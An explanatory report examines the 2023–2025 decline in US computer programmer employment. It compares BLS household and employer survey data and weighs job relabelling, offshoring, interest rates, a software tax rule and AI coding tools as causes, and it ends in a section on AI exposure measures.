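# The decline in US computer programmer employment and the role of AI

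## What did the 2025 reports claim, and who counts as a computer programmer?

In US employment statistics, a computer programmer writes, modifies and tests code, usually from someone else's design. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts programmers separately from software developers, who design applications and systems and may also write the code. Between about 2023 and early 2025, the number of programmers in one BLS survey fell by more than a quarter, while the number of software developers hardly changed. The fall followed OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write code, and several news outlets presented the decline as possibly the first case of AI replacing workers on a measurable scale.

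AI is one of several possible explanations for the decline. Employers may also have given programmers new job titles, moved the work to other countries, or cut staff they had hired during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap and technology firms were expanding fast. Choosing among these explanations depends partly on who counts as a programmer in the figures, which is less obvious than the headlines suggested.

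### The Washington Post column and the reports that followed

In March 2025, Washington Post columnist Andrew Van Dam drew attention to the fall in programmer employment, and Fortune covered it on 17 March. In *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that the twelve-month average of programmer employment had dropped by 27.5% since about 2023, to its lowest level since 1980. The United States had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980. The number peaked above 700,000 around the dot-com boom and has since fallen by about half. Because programmer employment is back at its 1980 level while total US employment has grown by nearly 75%, programmers' share of all jobs has fallen by more than 40% since 1980.

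Employment of software developers fell only 0.3% over the two years, according to two summaries of the column, Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years* and VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Taking Computer Programming Jobs*. Slashdot also reported that programmers were among the ten hardest-hit of more than 420 occupations. In a third summary, *Programmers Are Either Disappearing, or Being Called Something Else*, Desmond reports that the number of developers rose steadily to over two million. These accounts of developer employment are compatible if a long rise had levelled off by 2023.

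Van Dam was more careful about the cause than some of the headlines. He asked whether the fall could be "the first concrete evidence of generative AI replacing workers", as quoted by Desmond, and pointed to data from the AI company Anthropic on how heavily people used its chatbot for programming tasks. He also cited economists who warned that high interest rates and the technology industry's contraction after the pandemic had played a part.

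Mark Muro, who studies technology and work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told the Post that, "without getting hysterical", the rise in unemployment among programmers looked "at least partly like an early, visible labor market effect of AI". Many retellings wrongly attached this remark to the 27.5% fall in programmer employment. The Bureau assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A programmer whose employer changes her title to "software developer" drops out of the count of employed programmers but is not counted as unemployed. A jump in unemployment is therefore better evidence that people lost work than a fall in the employment count, though it does not show why they lost it.

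Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, suggested to the Post that jobs might be shifting within organisations, from occupations that AI can replace to those it complements. If so, AI could have caused much of the fall in programmers even though few of them had been dismissed. AI and relabelling would then not be entirely separate explanations, since AI might lead a firm to change both its programmers' work and their job titles.

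Fortune's own evidence for an AI effect was weak. Its main example was Klarna, a "buy now, pay later" lender that froze hiring after building a chatbot with OpenAI. Klarna claimed that the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time employees. As Rogelberg points out, that work was answering customer-service inquiries, not engineering. The case therefore has no direct bearing on programmers. The rest of the evidence was statements by chief executives. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in January that AI could do the coding work of mid-level engineers. Arvind Krishna of IBM expected AI to write 20 to 30% of code, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected up to 90%. But having AI write more code does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Krishna argued that more productive companies win market share and then make more products.

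### Programmers and developers in the official definitions

The federal classification of occupations gives computer programmers the code 15-1251 and software developers 15-1252. The *Computer Programmers* page on O*NET OnLine, the government's occupational database, defines programmers as people who create, modify and test code and scripts, working from specifications written by software developers or others. The *Computer Programmers* entry in the BLS career guide lists their duties as writing programs in languages such as C++ and Java, updating and expanding existing programs, and testing programs and fixing faulty lines of code.

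Developers start earlier in the process than programmers. According to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, they find out what users need, design the parts of an application or system, and plan how those parts will fit together. They also document the system, see that it is maintained, and make models and diagrams that show programmers what code to write. BLS says that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility.

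BLS acknowledges that many workplaces do not follow this division between design and coding. In some businesses programmers take on design work, and some developers write the code themselves instead of giving instructions to a programmer. Job titles do not reliably separate the two occupations either. O*NET OnLine includes "Java Developer" in its sample of titles for programmers, while BLS treats software engineers as a type of developer. Two people who do much the same work at different firms can therefore be classified in different occupations, and one person can move from one occupation to the other without changing employers. Some of these moves are ordinary promotions, since BLS notes that programmers with experience may become developers.

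There are also far fewer programmers than developers. BLS reports about 121,200 programmer jobs for 2024 and 1.7 million developer jobs for 2025, or roughly one programmer for every fourteen developers. It counts other people who write or test code separately, including web developers, data scientists and quality assurance testers. According to the Post, the median programmer earned $99,700 in 2023 and the median developer earned $132,270. The reported loss of a quarter of "programming jobs" therefore refers to a small and comparatively low-paid part of the software workforce, though readers of a headline may take it to mean a quarter of everyone who makes software for a living.

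### Two surveys, two counts

Half of 700,000 is about 350,000, nearly three times the 121,200 jobs in the Bureau's career guide. The larger figure comes from the household survey, formally the Current Population Survey (CPS), which Van Dam used. The smaller one comes mainly from the employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS).

Each month, interviewers for the household survey ask a sample of households about their members. One member often answers for the others. The respondent describes each job in ordinary words, and Census Bureau staff then assign it an occupation code. When the description is too vague to code, they impute one. BLS's *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey* acknowledges that some classification error will occur however careful the staff are. The survey includes the self-employed. It classifies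 each worker by their sole or main job, so someone who programs only as a sideline is not counted as a programmer.

The household survey's results come out monthly, so they show changes quickly, but they are noisy for a small occupation. Even at 350,000, programmers make up only about two in every thousand workers, so each month's sample includes few of them, and a handful of households can move the estimate. Van Dam's twelve-month average reduces this noise but does not remove it. Ranking 420 occupations by the size of their decline adds another problem, because the steepest declines will tend to include some that are partly due to chance.

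In the employer survey, establishments (individual workplaces such as an office or a plant) report how many employees they have in each occupation and what they pay them. State agencies collect most of the answers, and they contact a panel of about 186,000 to 189,000 establishments every May and another every November. The survey leaves out the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms, and its results appear once a year.

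One year's panels are too few for detailed estimates, so the Bureau pools six panels, which cover three years and about 1.1 million establishments. The May 2025 estimate in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) uses responses from every May and November between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and May 2025. About two thirds of the establishments responded. A statistical model estimates the mix of occupations at the others, and at all workplaces outside the sample, using responding establishments (usually ten) that are similar in industry, location, ownership, size and survey panel.

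The Bureau updates the size of each workplace using unemployment-insurance records from November 2024 and May 2025, but it still relies on older survey answers to divide those employees among occupations. If all six panels counted equally, the average answer behind the May 2025 estimate would date from February 2024. Under the same assumption, if every employer had dismissed a quarter of its programmers just before the final panel, only that panel would reflect the cut, and the published number would fall by about 4%. The real method is more elaborate, but the employer survey still spreads a sudden change over several years. The Bureau did not publish the May 2025 figures until 15 May 2026, when the oldest answers in them were three and a half years old.

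But the establishments in the employer survey's sample employ 84.7 million people, about 55% of the national total, so chance affects its estimates much less than it affects the household survey's.

None of this fully explains why one survey finds nearly three times as many programmers as the other. Self-employment is too rare to explain the gap, since BLS estimates that only 6% of programmers, or about 7,000 people, are self-employed. More likely, workers and employers describe the same jobs differently. Someone who tells an interviewer they are "a programmer" may well have an employer who reports them as a software developer. If so, a change in how people describe their work could change the household survey's count even if the work stayed the same.

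### The comparison with 1980

The 27.5% fall covers about two years. The "lowest since 1980" comparison covers 45 years and is much weaker, because the household survey has used six different sets of occupation codes in that time. Most of the dates below come from BLS. Those before 2000 come from *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS*, a paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and from the Bureau's announcement of the 1983 change.

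| Household survey data for | Occupation codes in use |
|---|---|
| 1976–1982 | 1970 Census |
| 1983–1991 | 1980 Census |
| 1992–1999 | 1990 Census |
| 2000–2010 | 2002 Census (adopted in January 2003, then applied back to January 2000) |
| 2011–2019 | 2010 Census |
| 2020 onwards | 2018 Census |

Some of these changes were small, such as the one between the 1980 and 1990 codes, but the change in January 1983 was large. In *Labor force data from the CPS to undergo revision in January 1983*, Bregger (1982) gave the Bureau's warning that comparing the new occupational data with past data, including continuing trends, "will not be possible". To help with comparison, the Census Bureau coded a fifth of the 1982 records under both systems. That was enough to link broad groups of occupations, but it was not feasible to link detailed occupations, such as programmers, between the old system, which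 had 428, and the new one, which had 503. The 1980 figure of more than 300,000 programmers predates this change.

The next large break in the series falls close to the peak. In January 2003 the survey adopted new occupation codes, which created what BLS's *Historical CPS employment for 1983‐99* calls "a complete break in comparability" at every level of detail. The Census Bureau had coded the records for 2000 to 2002 under both systems, so BLS could work out what percentage of each old category belonged in each new one. It used those percentages to rebuild the series for broad groups back to 1983. For detailed occupations, the official series on the newer codes begins only in 2000. BLS did publish conversion factors for them, but cautioned that the results are approximations and unlikely to suit precise comparisons between two dates.

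This matters more for programmers than for, say, carpenters. *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS* notes that the 1990 codes had no category for many of the computer jobs that exist today. People in such jobs had to be classified under an existing category, and "computer programmer" was an obvious choice for some of them. Part of the long decline from the dot-com peak may therefore reflect new categories that took in workers who would earlier have been classified as programmers, though the size of that part is unknown. The 2011 changes introduced dozens of new detailed occupations and redrew the boundaries of many others. This created another break in the data, and again BLS did not revise the older data.

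A change of occupation codes cannot account for the 27.5% fall from 2023 to 2025, because the survey used the same classification throughout. It adopted that classification in January 2020. The switch caused errors in a small number of occupations, which BLS fixed that September, as its *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* records. Federal agencies are due to start using a revised classification in 2028, according to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*.

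## How large is the fall, and is it continuing?

In the household survey, the number of programmers fell by between a sixth and a quarter up to 2024, depending on the starting year, but rose in 2025. In the employer survey, it has kept falling, most recently by 16% in the year to May 2025. Programmer employment is well below its 2022 level in both surveys.

### The household series since 2000

The longest consistent series of programmer employment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026), gives annual averages since 2000, some of which appear below. It excludes part-time and self-employed workers, so its totals are slightly lower than those for all programmers.

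| Year | Full-time employees (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 689 |
| 2019 | 425 |
| 2021 | 387 |
| 2022 | 422 |
| 2023 | 375 |
| 2024 | 325 |
| 2025 | 352 |

The size of the recent fall depends heavily on the starting year. The count dropped by 97,000, or 23%, from 2022 to 2024. The drop from 2021 to 2024 was smaller, at 62,000, or 16%, because the count rose by 35,000 in 2022. The Post's 27.5% figure comes from the same survey, but it covers all programmers and a slightly later two-year period.

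Most of the long decline came before generative AI. The count fell by 364,000 between 2000 and 2024, and about 73% of that fall (267,000) had happened by 2022. More than half of it had happened by 2003, in the slump after the dot-com boom.

But on this measure, the long decline had more or less stopped for the thirteen years before the recent fall. The count was 431,000 in 2009 and 422,000 in 2022, and it stayed between 387,000 and 450,000 throughout. It then fell 23% from 2022 to 2024, the steepest two-year percentage fall in the series and slightly steeper than the 22% drop from 2001 to 2003. If the figures are accurate, something changed after 2022 that the earlier trend does not explain.

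### How few programmers the household survey reaches

The household survey samples about 60,000 households a month, and roughly two thirds have responded in recent years. The responding households include about 80,000 people aged 16 or over, of whom about 48,000 have jobs. Programmers made up about 0.23% of employed people in 2025, so a typical month's sample includes only about 110 of them.

The full-time series rests on even fewer respondents because it comes from the survey's earnings questions, which interviewers ask only a quarter of the sample each month. That means about 25 full-time programmers a month, or roughly 300 a year. In a simple random sample, the standard error of a count that small is about one divided by the square root of 300, or just under 6%. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 40,000 people either way on the 2025 figure of 352,000. This is only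 a rough guide, because the real survey samples households in clusters and weights the answers to match population totals.

The margin of error is wider for a change between two years than for a single year's figure, because both figures are uncertain. For neighbouring years it is about 55,000, so either the fall of 50,000 in 2024 or the rise of 27,000 in 2025 could be due to chance. The fall from 2022 to 2024 is large enough to rule out chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The fall from 2022 to 2025 was 70,000, or 17%, which is only just outside its margin of error.

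The 2025 average also covers only eleven months. According to BLS, there were no household interviews for October because federal funding lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The missing month makes the estimate slightly noisier but is unlikely to have caused the rise.

### The employer survey's steeper decline

The less noisy employer survey shows a larger fall. The table compares it with the household series for full-time employees.

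| Year | Household survey (full-time employees) | Employer survey (May) | Household count divided by employer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 540,000 | 396,020 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 199,540 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 387,000 | 152,610 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 422,000 | 132,740 | 3.2 |
| 2024 | 325,000 | 109,870 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 352,000 | 92,230 | 3.8 |

The earliest employer figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006*. Since then the employer count has fallen by 77% and the household count by 35%.

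The employer survey's count of programmers began its recent decline before ChatGPT's release. It fell by 13% between May 2021 and May 2022, the date of the estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). The last survey responses used in that estimate arrived six months before the release. The household survey's count of programmers rose over the same period.

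The 24% drop between 2019 and 2021 is harder to interpret because some of it may come from changes in measurement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new estimation method with the May 2021 figures, which were also the first based entirely on the 2018 occupation codes. The 2019 figures used a mix of old and new codes. The pandemic also lowered response rates. Chance explains little of the drop, since the bureau's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* puts the standard error of the 2019 count at 1.6%, or about 3,200 programmers.

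The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest estimate fell 16%, from 109,870 programmers in May 2024 to 92,230 in May 2025, but this does not show that employers cut 16% of their programmers in those twelve months. Each estimate combines six half-yearly survey panels, and the two estimates share four of them. The change comes mainly from replacing the November 2021 and May 2022 panels with those of November 2024 and May 2025. If all panels counted equally, the two new ones would have to average about 53,000 fewer programmers than the two they replaced, which were three years older. Much of that decline could have happened in 2023 or early 2024.

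The May 2022 and May 2025 estimates have no survey panels in common, so comparing them avoids the overlap. The estimated number of programmers fell by 31% between those dates. However, the typical survey response dates from early 2021 for the first estimate and early 2024 for the second, so even this comparison shows little about what employers did during 2025.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The employer count pools three years of data, which can explain why it fell in 2025 while the household count rose. Averaged over three years, the household count also falls, from 374,000 in 2022–2024 to 351,000 in 2023–2025. An 8% rise in 2025 becomes a 6% fall because the high 2022 figure drops out of the average. For the same reason, the employer count could keep falling for a year or two after programmer employment stabilised.

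When both surveys are pooled over three-year periods, the employer count fell by 31% between 2020–22 and 2023–25, while the household count fell by 12%. Pooling therefore does not explain the gap, and sampling error is probably too small to explain it.

It also does not explain why the household count is nearly four times the employer count. The gap is harder to explain because the employer survey includes part-time workers and the household series in the table does not. The most likely reason is that workers and employers describe the same jobs differently. If employers changed job titles faster than workers changed how they describe their work to interviewers, the gap would widen and the employer survey would overstate the loss of programming work. But if some people in the household count are developers by the Bureau's definition, its rises and falls may partly reflect changes in developer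 employment.

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey offers a third count. It too is a survey of households, but it goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year, so its estimates are more precise. Data USA, a website that presents federal statistics, uses it to put the number of programmers at 427,639 in 2018 and 297,506 in 2024, with a margin of error of 13,378 on the later figure. That is a fall of 30% in six years, or just under 6% a year. (The site mislabels the six-year total as an annual average.)

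The larger survey supports the idea that the gap depends on whether households or employers answer. Its 2024 count is close to the household survey's 325,000 and about 2.7 times the employer survey's 109,870. If the household survey's small sample had caused the gap, a much larger sample of households should have produced a count closer to the employer figure.

It also suggests a less abrupt decline than the household survey does. Its count fell by 4.2% between 2023 and 2024, while the household series fell by 13%. The 4.2% estimate has a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points, so employment may not have changed. The one-year change implies a 2023 count of about 310,500, so roughly nine tenths of the fall since 2018 had happened by 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. These figures do not show how the earlier losses were spread between 2018 and 2023.

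### Unemployment among programmers

Unemployment among programmers was low in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* puts their rate at 2.2%, compared with 3.3% for software developers and 4.3% for all workers. Muro reported a rise in early 2025, but programmers' average rate for the year was about half the national rate.

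This unemployment rate is weak evidence that programmers were safe, because it is based on very few survey respondents. It represents about 8,000 unemployed people in a labour force of 389,000. Each person in the monthly sample stands for roughly 3,400 people, so only two or three respondents in a typical month were unemployed programmers. One or two more would have raised that month's rate by about a percentage point or more. The much higher rate of 10.6% for web developers has the same problem, since it also represents about 8,000 people, in a labour force of only 74,000.

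Unemployment among programmers can also stay low while the occupation shrinks. A programmer who loses a job and finds another as a developer is no longer unemployed, and one who retires or stops looking for work leaves the labour force. Retirement may matter a good deal, because the largest five-year age group among programmers in 2024 was 55 to 59, with about 36,000 people, or 12% of the total, according to Data USA. Employers could cut the number of programmers considerably by not replacing those who leave.

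### The Bureau's projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the decline to continue, but slowly. It projected a fall of 9.6% from 2023 to 2033, from 139,400 jobs to 126,000, according to the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. A year later, BLS projected a fall of 6% from 2024 to 2034, from 121,200 jobs to 113,900. It still expected about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force.

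The second projection is for a milder decline from a much lower base. The 121,200 jobs estimated for 2024 were already fewer than the 126,000 that the previous edition had projected for 2033. By the Bureau's figures, employment fell more in one year than it had been projected to fall in ten.

Programmer employment has probably fallen below the projected level again. The projections include the self-employed, but the employer survey's count of 92,230 for May 2025 does not. Adding about 7,000 self-employed programmers gives roughly 99,000, while scaling up the survey count by the 2024 ratio between the two measures gives about 102,000. Both estimates are more than 10,000 below the level projected for 2034.

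In August 2026 the Bureau projected that employment in computer and mathematical occupations would grow by 7.3% from 2025 to 2035, about twice as fast as total employment. But three of the ten computer occupations in its career guide are projected to decline, according to Appalachian State University's *Demand Growing Again for CompSci Majors*. The university attributes much of that decline to people moving between occupations, such as programmers who become software developers.

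The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections have been slow to reflect the fall, partly because of how they are made. *Employment Projections* (2026) describes them as a scenario, not a forecast. The Bureau extends historical relationships in the data, assuming that productivity and technology will advance at about their past pace. It also assumes full employment in the final year and does not try to predict recessions or booms. It warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

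If the Bureau assumed that AI would raise productivity growth equally in every industry, its projections would show higher output but the same number of jobs, because they assume full employment. To project which jobs AI would add or remove, the Bureau would need data on how the gains will differ between industries, which it does not have. It considers guesses too speculative, so it adjusts for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. It also notes that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers and workers take time to fit new tools into their work.

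This caution reduces the risk of overreacting to a new technology, but it also means that the projections will lag if AI changes an occupation quickly. They are therefore poor evidence that AI's effect on programmers will be small. The 2024–34 projection makes some allowance for AI, since BLS expects companies to use it to automate repetitive programming tasks and expects some of the more skilled tasks to shift to developers. But BLS still projected a loss of only 7,200 programmer jobs over the decade, while the employer survey's count fell by 17,640 between May 2024 and May 2025 alone.

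## Can relabelling, offshoring or higher interest rates explain the fall?

Relabelling, offshoring and higher interest rates could each explain part of the fall, but none explains all of it. Relabelling programmers as developers fits the employer survey, in which developers gained more jobs than programmers lost. Higher interest rates fit the timing, but they don't explain why programmers fared so much worse than developers. Offshoring fits the long decline since 2000 better than the sharp drop after 2022.

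### Relabelling

An employer can relabel a programmer as a "software developer" without changing her work. It can also stop employing people who only write code and have its developers do the coding. The Bureau expects something like the second change, projecting that some skilled programming tasks will shift to developers. Unlike relabelling, this can put programmers out of work, because the developer jobs may go to other people.

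Either way, the number of programmers and developers together should hold steady or grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.53 million developers in its employer survey for May 2022 and 1.69 million for May 2025. The table adds the bureau's May 2024 figures, as well as programmers and the three other occupations in the same official group.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022–25 |
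|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −31% |
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +10% |
| Programmers and developers together | 1,667,530 | 1,764,310 | 1,780,120 | +7% |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 196,420 | 199,800 | 186,740 | −5% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 78,860 | 70,190 | −21% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 111,400 | 113,330 | +16% |
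| All five occupations | 2,049,920 | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | +5% |

Programmer employment fell by 40,510 while developer employment rose by 153,100. Even if employers had relabelled all the lost programmer jobs as developer jobs, that would account for only about a quarter of the rise in developer jobs.

But the total would also have risen if employers had dismissed 40,510 programmers and hired 153,100 other people as developers. The lost programmer jobs equal 2.6% of the 2022 developer count, which is less than the usual annual growth in developer jobs. That growth therefore hides what happened to the programmers.

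The survey pools three years of responses, which also makes the total harder to interpret. The May 2022 estimate includes answers from as far back as November 2019, so some of the growth recorded after May 2022 comes from the hiring boom of 2021 and early 2022. The combined count could therefore have risen even if firms had added few developers after 2022. Its growth had slowed to 0.9% in the year to May 2025, about the same as for all US jobs.

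The household survey gives less support to relabelling. Its count of developers fell by 0.3% over the two years in which the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter. With about two million developers and a loss of roughly 100,000 programmers, the combined count would have fallen by around 4%. However, only about 2,000 developers are interviewed in a year, so sampling error could easily hide a real gain of 100,000.

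In the employer survey, programmers' average pay rose only 2.3% between May 2022 and May 2025, from $102,790 to $105,170. Developers' pay rose 11% over the same period, and the average for all workers rose 13%. If retirements had made programmers scarce, their pay should have risen faster.

Selective relabelling could produce the same figures. If the programmers who kept their title got the same 11% raise as developers, those who left the category must have earned about $122,000 on average in 2022, compared with about $94,000 for those who stayed. The average for those who left would then be not far below the developers' average of $132,930, which would make sense if employers gave the developer title to their best-paid programmers. But weak demand for programmers would also have held down their pay, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the averages.

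The shift towards developers also began long before generative AI. In the early 2000s the employer survey counted about 430,000 programmers and 680,000 software engineers, the category that became software developers. The ratio rose from fewer than two software engineers per programmer then to 18 developers per programmer in May 2025.

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that the software publishing industry employed 17,220 programmers in May 2017, or 4.7% of its workforce, and 8,330 in May 2022, or 1.4%. By then it also employed 162,130 developers. The industry's total employment grew by about two thirds over those five years, so a business slump cannot explain the fall in programmers. Nor can ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. Relabelling could explain the fall, but so could sending coding abroad while keeping design work in the US.

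Data that follow individual workers would help to separate these cases. If a programmer appears a year later as a developer at the same firm, on similar pay, the employer has probably just changed her title. A large raise suggests a promotion, and a spell without work suggests that she lost her job. The household survey returns to the same addresses a year later, so researchers can link the two sets of answers. But the survey reaches few programmers, and errors in classifying jobs will make some people seem to change occupation when they have not.

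Payroll records with job titles cover many more people, but they would not show whether the work had changed along with the title. To find out, researchers would need descriptions of what people did before and after the title changed, or the wording of job advertisements.

### Offshoring

A programmer's work is easier to send abroad than a developer's, because a firm can email a specification to a contractor in another country, while a developer also has to find out what the users want. Offshoring should therefore reduce the number of programmers more than the number of developers, and both surveys show this pattern.

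In its older occupational outlooks, BLS cited competition from lower-paid programmers abroad as a reason to expect programmer employment to decline, but it expected the decline to be slow. For 2016 to 2026, it projected a loss of 21,300 programmer jobs out of 294,900. By 2024 its estimate was down to 121,200, a drop about eight times as large as the loss projected for the whole decade. Changes in occupation codes and survey methods may account for some of that drop.

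BLS does not mention foreign competition in its current outlook, but the careers website Vault still does. Vault says in one profile that programmers face growing competition from foreign firms that do the work at lower cost. It lists overseas outsourcing, AI and computer users who write their own programs as reasons for a projected decline, but these reasons do not show how many jobs went abroad.

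The timing suggests that offshoring contributed more to the early decline than to the later one. US firms were sending more software work to India in the early 2000s, when more than half of the household survey's long decline took place. But the dot-com bust came at the same time, so offshoring cannot explain all of that fall. Between 2009 and 2022, the survey's count of programmers barely changed. If offshoring had been steadily removing programming jobs, the count should have kept falling.

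The employer survey shows a steadier decline. Its count of programmers fell by about 4% a year from 2006 to 2011, when *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* put it at 320,100, and by about 6% a year from 2011 to 2019. Work moving gradually abroad could produce rates like these. The decline then sped up to about 13% a year from 2019 to 2022, perhaps partly because of the change in survey methods, and continued at about 11% a year to 2025.

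Remote work could also have sped up offshoring. Once a firm has learned to manage programmers who never come to the office, it is easier to hire them in another country. This is the strongest argument that offshoring was a cause of the recent fall, and it fits the timing in the employer survey better than in the household survey. In the household survey, the number of programmers rose in 2022, when remote work was already common, and fell only afterwards.

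Testing directly whether offshoring explains the fall would require yearly figures on how much programming US companies buy abroad, including from their own foreign subsidiaries. Coding would have to be counted separately from design to see whether it jumped after 2022. Offshoring is a plausible cause of the long decline, but its role in the recent one is unproven without these figures.

### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

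Firms usually pay for software well before it earns them anything. When interest rates rise, those future earnings are worth less today, and investors become less willing to fund companies that are losing money. Firms then start fewer projects and need fewer people to write code. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by July 2023.

Many technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online activity to last.

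Job postings began falling even earlier. Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and by early 2025 they were about a third below the pre-pandemic level. The fall began months before ChatGPT appeared, so something else must have started it, though AI could still have made it deeper or longer.

Over-hiring explains less of the fall in programmer employment than these figures suggest, because the boom did not add many programmers. In the household survey, reversing the entire 2022 gain would account for only about a third of the fall that followed. The employer survey shows no boom in programmers at all. Higher interest rates could explain the rest only if they pushed employment below its pre-boom level.

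A change in tax law added to the pressure on software firms. Until 2022, companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A provision of the 2017 tax law then required them to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad.

A company that took in $1 million and spent all of it on US software staff could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the rule treated that year as half a year. It therefore owed $189,000, the 21% corporate tax on the remaining $900,000, even though it had made no profit. A large, profitable company could pay this more easily than a start-up with little cash.

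In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign work. Both versions of the law favour US staff over foreign staff, so the tax change is unlikely to have led firms to move programming abroad after 2022. It also does not explain why programmers did worse than developers, since the rule covers software development costs regardless of workers' job titles.

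Software postings partly recovered in 2026, when AI coding tools were far more capable than in 2023. This counts against the view that AI caused most of the earlier collapse. But it does not show which other cause mattered most, because the Federal Reserve had begun cutting rates in September 2024 and the tax deduction had returned in 2025. The postings also do not separate programmers from developers, so a recovery in developer hiring alone could have produced the same increase.

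### Why did developers escape?

A general slump in technology should have hurt developers as well as programmers. It seems to have slowed the growth in developer numbers without causing a large fall. In the employer survey, the number of developers grew by about 4% a year from May 2022 to May 2024, and by 2% the following year.

The Bureau has become less optimistic about developers too. In August 2026 it projected 10% employment growth for them over the next decade, down from 16% in the previous edition. But Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher. Developers may have lost some of the jobs they gained in the boom between those years, which this comparison would miss, but they did not lose close to a quarter of their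 jobs.

One possible reply is that programmers and developers work in different industries, and that the slump hit programmers' industries harder. BLS's occupational profiles give the share of each occupation that worked in its main industries in 2024.

| Industry | Share of programmers | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design and related services | 31% | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 7% | 8% |
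| Finance and insurance | 6% | 10% |
| Software publishers | 4% | 9% |

Programmers and developers are spread across these industries in similar ways. Adding up the smaller of the two shares in each row gives an overlap of at least 47%. The true overlap is probably larger, because the profiles list only the main employers.

If programmers and developers in the same industry always gained or lost jobs at the same rate, the matched 47% would contribute nothing to the gap of about 41 percentage points between the 31% fall in programmers and the 10% rise in developers. The remaining 53% would have to produce the whole gap, so employment in the remaining programmers' industries would need to have grown about 76 points less, on average, than in the remaining developers' industries. Industries rarely diverge that much in three years, so differences in industry can explain only a small part of the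 gap.

Programmer employment also appears to have fared far worse than developer employment within software publishing. Estimates based on BLS's rounded shares put the industry's programmer employment at about 4,800 in 2024, down from 8,330 in May 2022. They put developer employment at about 152,000 in 2024 and 172,000 in 2025, compared with 162,130 in May 2022. The programmer figures are rough, since the 2022 count has a standard error of 15%.

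There is some evidence that the slump hurt developers in computer systems design, the largest employer of both occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,240 developers there in May 2022, and the shares in its later profiles imply about 500,000 in 2025. The number of programmers in the industry fell much more steeply, though over a longer period, from 98,900 in May 2017 to about 38,000 in 2024. *Is AI reducing employment for software coders?* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service FRED, summarises research that also attributes the slowdown to something specific to coding jobs rather than to a slowing industry.

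A better reply is that firms under pressure do not cut every kind of job equally. A manager cutting a software team may keep people who can both design and code, and lay off those who only code. When business improves, the manager has little reason to divide the work again. The slump would then explain the timing of the job losses, and the merging of coding with design would explain why programmers lost more jobs than developers did.

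The dot-com bust offers some support for this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey count of full-time programmers fell by 197,000 between 2000 and 2003. It had regained only 48,000 of that by 2006, and in 2007 it dropped below its 2003 level. It is too early to say whether the recent fall will follow the same pattern, because the rise in 2025 could be due to chance.

If higher interest rates were the main cause, the number of programmers should keep rising as hiring recovers. If only developer employment recovers, the hiring slump may have started the fall in programmers, but something else is keeping their jobs from coming back. That could be offshoring, AI or the merging of coding with design.

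## How much of the fall can be traced to AI?

AI probably caused part of the fall in programmer employment, but no study has measured how much. The closest estimate, by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, covers a much wider group of coding jobs. If AI had reduced programmer employment by as much as it may have reduced employment in that group, it would account for a little over a quarter of the fall. About half of the fall came in 2023, when AI tools could do little of a programmer's work.

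### Why programmers look vulnerable

A programmer turns someone else's specification into working code. Language models are well suited to this because the specification can serve as their instructions, and running the code shows whether it works. In a 2026 analysis, the economist Gad Levanon argues that jobs are most at risk when a firm can specify the output, produce it and check it without much human judgement. Software developers' design work is harder to specify and check.

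Programmers also rank first in Anthropic's 2026 measure of "observed exposure", which is based on how people use its chatbot, Claude. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Tasks that users hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they work on with Claude get half. Anthropic then averages across each occupation's tasks, weighting them by the time workers spend on them. Programmers score 75%, compared with 33% for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole.

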